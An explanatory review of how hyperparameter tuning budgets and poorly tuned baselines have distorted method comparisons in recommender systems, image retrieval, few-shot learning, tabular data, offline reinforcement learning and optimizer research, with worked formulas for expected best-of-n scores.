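Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, noticed that the published baseline scores looked odd. Two of them, 0.8256 and 0.803, were for the same method under different names. Bayesian matrix factorization had been among the best methods in the Netflix Prize, a contest that ended in 2009, but its published score of 0.8197 was among the worst.

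Rendle and colleagues reran the baselines with longer vectors and a careful set-up. Ordinary matrix factorization had an error of 0.7720. The Bayesian version had an error of 0.7633, which matched the best new method from five years of papers, at 0.7634. Adding information about dates and viewing histories, as Netflix contestants had done, reduced the error to 0.7485. Part of that improvement comes from extra information, including which films each user had rated in the test data, though not the ratings themselves. Rendle and colleagues say that a stricter version was slightly worse.

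The published significance tests did not detect the poor set-up, because all the repeated runs shared it. One paper's poor result for the Bayesian method had a standard deviation of only 0.0004, while the re-run improved on the earlier score by 0.056. Rendle and colleagues also doubt that a hyperparameter search solves the problem, because someone new to a method may search the wrong ranges, or not know that it needs shuffled data or a particular starting point.

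The Netflix Prize avoided poorly tuned baselines because contestants gained from any improvement, including a better run of an old method. Between 2007 and the end of the contest, their lowest error for plain matrix factorization fell from 0.9094 to about 0.90, where a difference of 0.01 was large. Journals and conferences reward novelty, so a better score for an old method is hard to publish. Rendle and colleagues would therefore rather authors use standard benchmarks on which the whole community has tuned the baselines than run as many baselines as possible themselves. In their view, copying a score is fine if experts on that method produced it on exactly the same test, which was not true of the early scores on MovieLens 10M.

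### How many papers report their tuning?

Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone’s a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, read 21 papers from five conferences in 2022. Only two reported the search ranges, search procedure and final values for every model and dataset. Six did not describe how the baselines were tuned, and four used default settings or values from the original papers. Twelve linked to a code repository, but two of the links did not lead to anything useful, and the other ten repositories contained neither the baselines nor the hyperparameter search code.

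Poor documentation does not prove poor tuning, and Shehzad and Jannach admit that their own earlier papers had the same gaps. To show the possible effect of poor tuning, they ran seven neural models on three datasets, first with arbitrary settings and then after 10 to 50 search steps. On MovieLens 1M, the tuned models had NDCG scores between 10.0 and 30.0, and the untuned ones between 0.6 and 7.1. The worst tuned model beat the best untuned one on all three datasets, so researchers could have presented any of the seven as a new state of the art by tuning it and leaving the others untuned.

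This is an extreme case, since published baselines are usually better tuned. A researcher who included the popularity list would also have realised that something was wrong, because it scored 16.2 on MovieLens 1M, more than double the best untuned model. Leaving out a strong rival is a more realistic problem. EASE^R, a linear model with one hyperparameter, beat all seven tuned neural models on all three datasets, scoring 34.3 on MovieLens 1M.

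### SASRec and BERT4Rec

Tuning was only part of a long disagreement about two models for sequential recommendation, which takes the order of a user's choices into account. Both use the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. SASRec, from 2018, reads a user's history from left to right and predicts the next item at every step. BERT4Rec, from 2019, hides random items in the history during training and predicts them from the items on both sides. To make a recommendation, it predicts a hidden item added to the end of the history.

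The original BERT4Rec paper reported NDCG scores 5% to 14% higher than SASRec's on four datasets. Petrov and Macdonald (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, found 134 comparisons of the two models in 40 later papers. BERT4Rec won 86, SASRec won 32, and 16 were ties. On MovieLens 1M, where the original paper had reported a clear win for BERT4Rec, it did not win 5 of the 13 comparisons.

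Petrov and Macdonald traced much of the conflict to training time. With its default settings, the original BERT4Rec code stopped training far too early and needed up to 30 times as much training to match the published results. On MovieLens 1M, the version in the RecBole library scored 5.5 on NDCG@10 with default settings, while their own version scored about 15.6. They concluded that BERT4Rec was the better model if trained long enough.

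The re-runs had fixed the training time but not the difference in loss functions. SASRec used binary cross-entropy with one true item and one random negative, while BERT4Rec used softmax cross-entropy over every item in the catalogue. To see why this matters, suppose a catalogue has 3,416 films, as MovieLens 1M does, and the model gives the correct film a score of 2. Ten wrong films score 3 and the other 3,405 score −1. The model ranks those ten films too high.

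A single random negative has about a 0.3% chance of being one of the ten. It is almost always a film the model already ranks low, so the loss is only 0.44 and the model learns very little. The softmax loss on the same scores is 5.29. It includes all ten troublesome films at every step and pushes each of them down about 55 times as hard as it pushes a film that scores −1. Sampling 3,000 negatives comes close to this because the sample would include about nine of the ten.

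Klenitskiy and Vasilev (2023), in *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss*, gave SASRec the softmax loss and left its design alone. They also trained GRU4Rec, an older recurrent network, with the same loss. The scores are NDCG@10, multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | SASRec, original loss | BERT4Rec | GRU4Rec, softmax | SASRec, softmax over all items | SASRec, softmax with 3,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
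| MovieLens 1M | 13.41 | 15.37 | 16.48 | 18.21 | 18.57 |
| MovieLens 20M | 10.67 | 17.03 | 17.30 | 18.33 | 18.72 |
| Steam | 5.06 | 6.62 | 6.10 | 6.41 | 6.52 |
| Amazon Beauty | 1.26 | 1.87 | 1.63 | 3.27 | 2.95 |
| Yelp | 1.15 | 2.23 | 2.16 | 2.46 | 2.37 |

With its original loss, SASRec scored lower than BERT4Rec on all five datasets. With the softmax loss, it scored higher on all but Steam. BERT4Rec also took 1.5 to 7 times as long to train as SASRec with the full softmax. Petrov and Macdonald were right about the two models as released, but BERT4Rec's advantage came mostly from the loss. More tuning trials for SASRec would not have shown this unless the search included the softmax loss.

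The new ranking also has weaknesses. All the sequential models were trained with the same learning rate and batch size, which may not suit them equally. On MovieLens 1M, BERT4Rec reached its best validation score on pass 197 of a maximum of 200, so it may still have been improving when training stopped. On the other datasets, its training stopped well before the limit.

Klenitskiy and Vasilev also list the best MovieLens 1M scores from five other papers, which range from 11.5 to 16.9, all below SASRec's 18.57. This doesn't show that SASRec beats those newer models, because the scores for ordinary SASRec in the same list vary from 9.1 to 13.4, depending on the paper. When they shortened the histories from 200 items to 50, their own ordinary SASRec score fell from 13.41 to 11.35.

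### Image retrieval

Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same kind close together, so that a search with one photograph of a bird finds others of its species. The test uses species the network has not seen in training. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined this field, in which recent papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of old methods.

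"A Metric Learning Reality Check" reports several differences between papers that had nothing to do with the methods they proposed. Papers started from different networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Before any further training, the top match for a bird photograph was the right species 41.1% of the time with one of these networks and 51.1% with another. Some papers represented images with longer vectors than their rivals did, which raises accuracy. Many papers described a simple way of cropping training images, but the official code for some of them used a more elaborate one that reduces overfitting. According to a comment in the code for one 2019 paper, a training trick that the paper didn't report added 2 points on the bird dataset. Most papers also had no validation data and chose their settings on the test data.

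One old baseline, the triplet loss, is a margin loss like TransE's that compares three images, two of the same class and one of a different class. Some of its low published scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only N/3 triplets from each batch of N images, or about 10 of the 2,688 possible triplets in a batch with four images from each of eight classes. The code also set the margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores.

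Musgrave and colleagues gave 13 loss functions the same starting network, vector length, cropping and batch size. They tuned each loss with 50 steps of Bayesian optimisation, using only the training classes, and averaged the final scores over 10 runs. The table shows how often the nearest image was of the right class, in per cent:

| Loss | Birds | Cars | Online products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
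| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA (2017) | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple (2019) | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive loss, which works on pairs of images instead of triplets, scored highest on birds. On cars and products, the best newer losses beat it by 3 to 4 points, well outside the margin of error. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend since 2006 as roughly flat. That is fair compared with claims of 100% improvement, but the newer losses did make small gains on cars and products.

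### Learning from few images

*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) studied image classification with little training data, usually about 50 images per class. It compared eight specialised methods from 2017 to 2021 with an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy loss. Each method got 100 or 250 tuning trials on each of six datasets, which ranged from everyday photographs to medieval handwriting. The search stopped unpromising trials early and covered learning rate, batch size, weight decay and any method-specific settings.

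The ordinary network averaged 67.9% accuracy. Only one specialised method, Harmonic Networks, beat it, averaging 68.7%, and the next best specialised method averaged 64.9%. Default settings explain much of the change from the published results. On one small photograph dataset, tuning the learning rate and weight decay raised accuracy from about 46% with the usual values to about 58% with the best ones.

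Brigato and colleagues could compare three published results with their own on similar set-ups. Their baseline scored about 12, 6 and 18 points higher than the published baselines. The specialised methods changed by about −0.5, −2 and +5 points. The table shows what this did to each method's lead over its baseline, in percentage points:

| Method | Data | Published lead | Lead after tuning both |
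|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hybrid networks | small photographs | about +8 | −4.0 |
| Harmonic Networks | small photographs | about +6 | −1.7 |
| Full convolution | ImageNet sample | about +5 | −8.4 |

The published and new experiments used different random samples of the data, and Brigato and colleagues had removed some duplicate images from the test set of small photographs, which made it slightly harder. Neither difference is likely to explain gaps this large. The original papers apparently tuned their own methods nearly as well as possible and left the baselines at settings that suit large datasets.

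### Did the re-runs treat the new methods fairly?

Researchers whose models were re-run seldom answered questions about them. SpectralCF had beaten the best simple method by 50% on the MovieLens files its developers published, but it lost badly on a new random split. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that popular films were far too common in the published test file for a random draw. They asked the developers why and got no explanation.

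A more general objection is that the people who re-run a model may not know how to get its best results. This objection is weak for most of the 2019 recommender results, because the neural models ran with their original code, data and best settings. But Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did not search for better settings, and left that for later work. Rendle and colleagues accept that the newer methods on MovieLens 10M might also improve with more careful tuning, which they would see as more evidence that running any method well is difficult.

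The objection has more force where a shared protocol fixes settings for every method. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 images, and a loss called FastAP did poorly on bird images. With batches of 256, it did about as well as the other losses. Brigato and colleagues chose the length of training and the number of trials after early experiments with the ordinary network, which may have favoured that network. They also could not reconstruct the three loss functions of one rival, Dual Selective Kernel Networks, and tested only its network design, so its score of 64.6% does not measure the full published method.

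Henderson's group recommended checking that a re-run baseline matches its published score, and the same check works for new methods. The three specialised image methods in the table above pass, since each came within about 2 points of its published accuracy or exceeded it. DGCF, a 2020 recommender, failed when Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) ran its official code and settings for *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*. They got a recall@20 of 13.3% on the Gowalla dataset, against 17.9% in the original paper, and wrote to DGCF's authors without success. Another group's tuned version, with larger batches, had reached 17.3%, so a comparison using the official settings would have underrated DGCF. Even so, RP³β scored 18.3%, which is higher than DGCF's published figure.

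### Recommender research in 2025 and 2026

DGCF was one of 13 recent models in that 2025 study, all of which try to infer what a user wants at the moment, such as browsing or buying a gift. Shehzad and colleagues could run the code for 5 of the 13 (38%, close to the 39% in 2019). Each of the five lost to at least one tuned traditional method. With six traditional methods in the comparison, one might beat a model by luck, but RP³β beat DGCF on all three of its datasets.

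The paper on KGIN, one of the five models, also repeated old mistakes. It fixed the vector length at 64 for every model "for a fair comparison", although the best length differs between models. The shared data for one of its tests also leaked test items into training for 17,290 of 23,566 users. Berling and Svahn (2025) still described hyperparameter tuning in the field as often underreported or inconsistently applied.

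RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, opened a reproducibility track in 2020, giving the field a regular place to publish re-runs. Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed its first six years in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*. The track grew from 2 papers in 2020 to 22 in 2025, but much of the growth came from datasets, software and surveys, which the organisers began to accept in 2023. Only 17 papers reproduced a single earlier work. For 2026 the organisers narrowed the track to reproductions and resources such as datasets and software, and asked for more detail about hardware and software environments.

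Shared software has also spread, and many of the papers used a framework such as Elliot, RecBole or Cornac. These frameworks make it easier to run every model under the same conditions, but their defaults can still be poor, as they were for RecBole's BERT4Rec. Reporting is still often incomplete, even among reproducibility specialists. Of the 50 papers that Said and Bellogín analysed, 29 did not state how they had split the data, though some of these may be software papers with no split to report. Some papers gave their hyperparameters or tuning strategy, while others relied on a framework's defaults or omitted the details.

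## Reporting a score for every tuning budget, 2019 to 2026

Re-running old methods under one protocol takes a lot of compute, and it shows which method is better only at the protocol's tuning budget. Another remedy takes less compute because it uses results that researchers already have. Someone who tunes a method for 50 trials gets 50 validation scores but usually publishes the result of only the best configuration. Researchers can use all 50 scores to estimate what a smaller search would have found.

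### The expected best score after n trials

In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed replacing the single best score with a curve showing the best validation score a researcher should expect after each number of tuning trials. A reader could then compare a method that had 5 trials with one that had 100 by looking at both curves at 5 trials.

As before, F(x) is the probability that one trial scores x or less, and F(x)ⁿ the probability that the best of n independent trials does. Nobody knows F exactly, so Dodge and colleagues estimate it by the share of observed trials that scored x or less. Sort the N observed scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_N. A share i/N of them are at or below vᵢ, so the best of n trials is at or below vᵢ with estimated probability (i/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the same probability for the next score down leaves the probability that the best is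 exactly vᵢ. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the estimate:

expected best of n = Σᵢ vᵢ · [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ ]

This is the same as writing the N scores on slips of paper, drawing n slips and putting each one back before the next draw, and averaging the highest score over all possible sequences of n draws. The 2017 comparison of GANs approximated such an average by sampling thousands of sequences at random. The formula gives the exact average and needs no extra training runs.

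Suppose method A has trial scores of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 40, and method B has 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32. For n = 1, every score has a weight of 1/5, so the estimate is the plain average. For n = 5, the weights from lowest to highest score are 0.0003, 0.0099, 0.0675, 0.2499 and 0.6723. The full curves are:

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 31.2 |
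| 4 | 32.9 | 31.4 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 31.6 |

A paper would probably rank B first if it gave each method one trial and A first if it gave each method five. Both rankings would be right for their budgets. B is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials.

Method A's lead at five trials comes entirely from the score of 40. The estimate is 34.3 rather than 40 because another five trials might not find anything as good. If each new trial is equally likely to give any of the five scores, all five miss the 40 with probability (4/5)⁵, or about 33%. The curve must also stop at five trials, because we can't tell from five scores whether a longer search would find better configurations. Dodge and colleagues make no claim beyond the number of trials run.

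### Crossing curves in language research

Dodge and colleagues first tried the method on two programs that rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. One was logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and the other was a convolutional neural network (CNN). After 50 random trials each, the CNN's best validation accuracy was 40.5% and logistic regression's was 39.8%. But for budgets below about 10 trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score.

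The result also depends on whether one counts the budget in trials or in seconds. A trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, and a trial of the CNN took 39 seconds on a GPU, so 25 trials of logistic regression took as long as one trial of the CNN.

In another experiment, Dodge and colleagues tested ELMo, a language model whose word vectors change with the surrounding sentence, and plotted the results against the time budget. An earlier study by Matthew Peters and colleagues had found that keeping ELMo fixed worked better than fine-tuning it (continuing to train it on the new task). Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion for budgets between about six hours and a day. With ten days, fine-tuning was better, and with less than two hours, the older GloVe vectors beat both versions of ELMo.

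The curves can also give a rough idea of how much tuning went into a published score. Dodge and colleagues re-tuned four models from the paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The expected score of a simple word-overlap baseline matched its published score after 2 trials, while DGEM, the model proposed in the SciTail paper, needed 20. With a large budget, all four models substantially exceeded their published scores. Matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, took 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor.

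The original researchers probably tuned by hand, and experience may have led them to good settings in far fewer than 55 trials, so these numbers are not estimates of what they did. Dodge and colleagues also had to choose their own search spaces because the papers had not reported any, and they acknowledge that other ranges would have given different curves.

Few papers at the time contained enough information to draw such curves. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, and found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

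Knowing both methods' tuning budgets helps even without a curve of score against budget. If a method wins with a smaller budget than its rival, the win holds, because more tuning would only have improved its score. If it wins with a larger budget, the difference could come from the method, the budget or both. But Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair, because search spaces differ and researchers may have used past experience with a popular model to narrow its hyperparameter ranges before the counted tuning began.

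### Bias against variance

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) set out to prove and correct a statistical flaw in the formula. Its estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial. Because each slip of paper is put back after it is drawn, the same trial can come up twice, and the repeat cannot raise the best score.

Their alternative averages the highest score over every possible group of n different trials. If the i-th score is the highest in its group, the other n − 1 members must come from the i − 1 scores below it. With C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n trials out of N, the formula becomes:

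expected best of n = Σᵢ vᵢ · C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

In the example with five scores, there are ten groups of three. For method A, the highest score is 40 in six of the groups, 23 in three and 22 in one, so the estimate is 33.1. Method B's estimate is 31.5. The original formula put B slightly ahead at three trials, 31.2 to 31.0, so the two formulas rank the methods differently at that budget.

Tang and colleagues looked for the same effect in realistic data by tuning two neural networks that sort news articles by topic, an LSTM and a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP). They fitted a smooth distribution to each network's scores and simulated from it to get the true expected best score at every budget. The LSTM was harder to tune but better with enough trials. With samples of 25 trials, the original formula on average ranked the MLP above the LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25, where the LSTM was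 actually better.

They also tested confidence intervals. Researchers often compute these with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and measures how much the estimate varies. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of experiments, but with 50 observed trials, the intervals for the expected best of 20 contained it only about 70% of the time. This is probably because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed, so the bootstrap cannot account for better configurations that the search missed. Tang and colleagues point out that the intervals in the 2017 GAN study have the same weakness.

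The team behind *Show Your Work* replied a year later. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that their estimate was biased but argued that bias is only part of the error. An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in most experiments because it varies a lot from one sample to the next. The mean squared error counts both problems:

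mean squared error = bias² + variance

In simulations with 30 trials, the unbiased formula had the highest variance. A third formula, derived for comparison, had the lowest variance and the largest bias. The original formula was between the two in both variance and bias, and had the lowest mean squared error.

Dodge and colleagues then checked how often each formula ranked the wrong model first. They ran 100 trials each of a CNN and a simpler model on the sentiment data, and all three formulas ranked the CNN first at every budget. They simulated smaller studies by drawing between 15 and 30 of those trials for each model, 50,000 times for each sample size. The unbiased formula wrongly ranked the simpler model first more often than the two biased ones did, so they recommended keeping the original formula.

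This test covers only part of the dispute. Dodge and colleagues set the budget equal to the number of trials drawn, and in that case Tang's formula returns the best observed score, since there is only one group to average over. The experiment is good evidence that comparing two single best scores is riskier than comparing two smoothed estimates, but little evidence about smaller budgets, where Tang's formula averages over many groups. The CNN was also ahead at every budget, so unlike Tang's comparison of an LSTM and an MLP, this example had no late crossing that a downward bias could hide.

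A researcher can avoid most of the problem by running many more trials than the largest budget on the curve. With 100 trials, the original formula and Tang's give the top score nearly the same weight at n = 5 (4.9% and 5%) but very different weights at n = 100 (63% and 100%). Extra trials don't make the bootstrap intervals trustworthy near the end of the curve, though, and the 2021 reply compares only the estimates.

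### Decision trees and neural networks on tables

A similar curve became the main evidence in a long argument over tabular data, such as spreadsheets of customers or patients. Many practitioners prefer methods that combine large numbers of decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost. Papers on new neural networks for tabular data often reported matching or beating these methods, but usually on a few datasets and with varying amounts of tuning.

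Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree methods with four neural networks on 45 datasets. They ran about 400 random trials for each method and dataset, always starting with the default settings. For each budget of n trials, they took the configuration with the best validation score among the first n and recorded its test score. They repeated this 15 times, with the trials in a different random order each time. The resulting curves show test scores, which papers normally publish, while the curves in *Show Your Work* show validation scores.

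Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree methods were ahead of neural networks at every tuning budget, and the gap remained wide after hundreds of trials. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison because it shows that the neural networks didn't just need a little more tuning within the same search space. Each trial also generally took longer for the neural networks, so counting time would favour the trees even more. The main experiments used at most 10,000 training rows per dataset, and the result applied to the methods available in 2022. The team published every trial from their 20,000 hours of computing so that others could add new methods without repeating the search.

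Three years later, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets that its maintainers update as new methods appear. They ran nearly every model with its default settings and 200 random configurations, and agreed on the search spaces with the models' authors where they could. With tuning and ensembles of several tried configurations, the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees. Ensembling makes a best-of-n curve less informative, because a trial can improve the combined prediction without beating the best score so far.

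Both the datasets and the methods had changed between the two studies. Erickson and colleagues selected their datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates, and only 12 of the datasets in the 2022 benchmark met their criteria. The difference between the two studies' results therefore can't be attributed to improvements in neural networks alone.

On small datasets, the leaders in TabArena were foundation models, which researchers train once on a huge number of tables and then apply to new tables without further training. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this kind trained entirely on synthetic tables. The ratings below are for its classification results on TabArena, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means an expected 10 wins for every loss.

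| Method | Tuning on each dataset | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM-Auto | a language model designs input features | 1,941 |
| TabFM | none | 1,769 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | automatic search over many models | 1,670 |
| TabPFN-3 | none | 1,642 |
| RealMLP | hyperparameter search | 1,437 |

TabFM should beat the tuned neural network RealMLP in about 87% of comparisons, even though TabFM was not tuned on the dataset. No individual boosted-tree model was among the top twelve. The tuning curve for a model like TabFM is flat because its developers did the heavy computation beforehand. Search can still help, and the top entry, TabFM-Auto, uses the same model but has a language model write and test new input features for each dataset, so its search budget matters.

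### 160,000 trained policies

Most budget curves come from a few methods on a few datasets. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, which appeared in September 2026, provided a much larger set of trials. Nabil Omi and colleagues studied offline policy learning, in which a program learns to act from recorded behaviour without trying any actions itself. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half of them robot and maze tasks with continuous movements and half Atari games. They ran about 200 trials per pairing of algorithm and dataset, and the study took nearly a million hours on graphics processors.

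They scored each policy on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average performance in the recorded data. To summarise scores across many datasets, they used the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of scores before averaging, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from 1.

Omi and colleagues compared their tuned algorithms with the original authors' code, run with the settings those authors recommended or had used on the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets covered by both, the tuned versions did much better, and the order of the algorithms changed. On both measures, BCQ was ahead of IQL with the original settings but behind it after tuning. The tuned runs also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole change. Omi and colleagues checked the effect of the code for a third algorithm, CQL, and found that the original code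 performed about as well as their own.

Tuning also raised the ranking of some simple methods. Behaviour cloning, which learns to copy the recorded actions, often came last in earlier comparisons but ranked near the middle on the continuous tasks in this study. On the Atari games, a version that learns only from the better recordings came first, and ordinary behaviour cloning came second.

### How many trials until a ranking settles?

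Omi and colleagues used their 200 trials to ask how soon a smaller search would have given the same ranking. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of algorithms:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have τ = 1 and reversed ones have τ = −1. Ten algorithms make 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers τ from 1 to 43/45, or about 0.96.

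On the Atari games, agreement with the 200-trial ranking rose sharply in the first 10 to 25 trials and then stayed high. On the continuous tasks, agreement rose more slowly. Most of the gain in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking kept changing after the scores had nearly levelled off. A researcher who stops tuning when the scores level off may therefore have good policies but the wrong ranking of the algorithms.

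The Atari ranking may have settled faster partly because it was easier to get right. It included only five algorithms, or ten pairs, and the four pairs involving BCQ were never in much doubt because BCQ's interquartile mean was 0.05, while the other four algorithms scored between 0.84 and 0.99.

Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, but warn that continuous-control rankings can still change after that. They compare smaller searches with their own full search of 200 trials, so agreement has to approach 1 as the smaller search approaches that size. The analysis can't show whether the ranking would change again after 1,000 trials.

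The same data can help researchers decide whether to spend computing time on more configurations or more seeds. Over the full search, configurations caused more variation than seeds, but among the best quarter of configurations the two caused about equal variation. Omi and colleagues therefore scored each algorithm by the average of its best quarter, which depends less on one lucky run than the best score does. On the continuous tasks, this gave almost the same ranking as retraining one strong configuration with five seeds (τ = 0.94 for the interquartile mean and 0.83 for the optimality gap).

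The choice of datasets can matter as much as the number of trials. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 continuous datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both measures in 24.7% of the ten-dataset subsets and 15.5% of the twenty-dataset subsets. More tuning would not have fixed this, because every algorithm had already completed its full search.

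The study also tested new default hyperparameters for researchers who can't run even 25 tuning trials. The new defaults were the median value of each numerical hyperparameter among the best 10% of trials on each of the other datasets. On 25 environments left out of this calculation, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with a popular library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 with full tuning. The new defaults therefore recovered about half of the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new task.

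### When the budget alone reverses a ranking

Budget effects also complicate research on tuning software, where the number of trials is part of the task. *TRACE-CASH* (2026) evaluates programs that choose and tune forecasting models, using 200 trials on each of 41 tasks. The table below, from the same paper, gives the average rank of the best configuration each program has found so far, with lower ranks being better. TPE and SMAC3 are established tuning programs.

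| Program | Trials 1 to 75 | Trials 76 to 200 | All 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 4.15 | 4.81 | 4.56 |
| TPE | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| SMAC3 | 4.15 | 3.44 | 3.71 |

A paper that stopped at 75 trials would have recommended TPE and found SMAC3 no better than random search. SMAC3 was clearly ahead of both over the remaining trials. These results are averages without a significance test, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

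Rankings can reverse even when only the budget changes. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (Thomas, 2026) compared rules for choosing the next option to try in Bayesian optimisation. Greedy picks the option with the highest predicted score. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus for options whose scores are still uncertain, so it spends some early trials learning about options that may turn out badly.

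One test used GDSC2, a dataset of how cancer cells respond to drugs, and measured the share of runs that tried the best option at least once. Greedy led UCB by 0.050 with 50 trials, but UCB led by 0.035 with 100 trials on the same data, with the same prediction model and rules. On HPO-B, a collection of hyperparameter-tuning problems, Greedy ranked first and UCB last of the three methods compared with 20 trials, and the order reversed with 100. Thomas notes that rankings of optimizers also depend on the tuning budget.

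When the winner depends on the budget, an average over several budgets can support almost any conclusion. Suppose a benchmark runs a share w of its GDSC2 tests with 50 trials and the rest with 100. Greedy's average lead is

0.050 · w − 0.035 · (1 − w)

which is zero when w is about 0.41. A benchmark with more short tests than that would rank Greedy first, and one with fewer would rank UCB first, without anyone making an error. Thomas audited 40 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found that 98% did not vary the budget relative to the number of available options.

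Thomas also proposes a formula for predicting the better rule before running the comparison. It multiplies the trial budget, as a share of all the options, by a measure of how unreliable the initial predictions are. A large budget and poor initial predictions both favour exploration. The formula picked the better rule in 74.7% of 79 conditions, but in only 67.5% of 40 new conditions where its choices were registered in advance, against a target of 90%. It is not yet reliable enough to replace running the comparison at several budgets.

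## Equal budgets with different search spaces, 2019 to 2021

Two studies that give every method 50 trials can still find different winners if they search different settings. Optimizers, the rules that update a network's parameters during training, are the best-documented case. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups compared the same few optimizers on similar problems and reached different conclusions.

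The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it uses a small batch of examples to estimate the gradient g, which measures how fast the loss rises as a parameter increases, and moves the parameter the other way:

change = −η · g

Here η is the learning rate. Momentum, also called heavy ball, adds a fraction of the previous step, so steps in a consistent direction build up. Adam is an adaptive optimizer, which means that it also takes into account how large each parameter's gradients have recently been. Leaving out a correction for the early steps, its rule is

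change = −α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square.

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared SGD and momentum with three adaptive optimizers on four problems. For each optimizer they tried five learning rates, adding more if the best one was at the edge of the range, and tuned how the rate fell during training. They reported that with equal tuning, SGD and momentum beat the adaptive optimizers on every problem. They left the other hyperparameters at their defaults because a grid search over all of them would have taken too much computation.

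### Adam's epsilon

One of those defaults was ε, which is there to prevent division by zero and normally has the value 10⁻⁸. It can do much more than that. Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.01, so that m equals the gradient and √v equals its size:

| Optimizer | Step for gradient 1 | Step for gradient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
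| Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸, α = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Adam, ε = 100, α = 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

With a tiny ε, Adam moves two parameters about equally far even if one has consistently larger gradients. With a large ε, √v hardly affects the denominator, and Adam takes almost the same steps as SGD with a learning rate of α/ε. Tuning ε therefore also changes how adaptive Adam is.

According to *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025), the learning rate has to grow in proportion to ε when ε is large, but the two do not interact when ε is small.

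This affects how likely a given number of trials is to find good settings. Suppose a network trains well only if α/ε falls within a certain tenfold range, and the search lets α vary over 15 powers of ten. If the search draws α and ε separately, only about one trial in 15 has a suitable ratio, and there is an even chance that ten trials all miss. If a search with the same optimizer and number of trials instead draws the ratio itself from a hundredfold range that includes the good values, half of the trials are suitable, and the chance that all ten miss is below one in a thousand.

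### When one optimizer contains another

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, by Choi, Shallue and colleagues, turned this into a general argument. It treats an optimizer as an update rule together with the hyperparameters the researcher may tune, so Adam with ε fixed and Adam with ε free count as different optimizers. One optimizer includes another if its hyperparameters can be set to match the other's updates as closely as desired, whatever the other's settings. Momentum includes SGD, because setting the momentum coefficient to zero gives SGD exactly. Adam includes momentum, because its updates approach those of momentum as ε and the learning rate grow together.

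A fully tuned optimizer can therefore never do worse than one it includes as a special case. If Adam loses to momentum, the search has missed good settings for Adam. The argument does not establish how many trials it takes to find those settings, and some of them could be too extreme to be practical.

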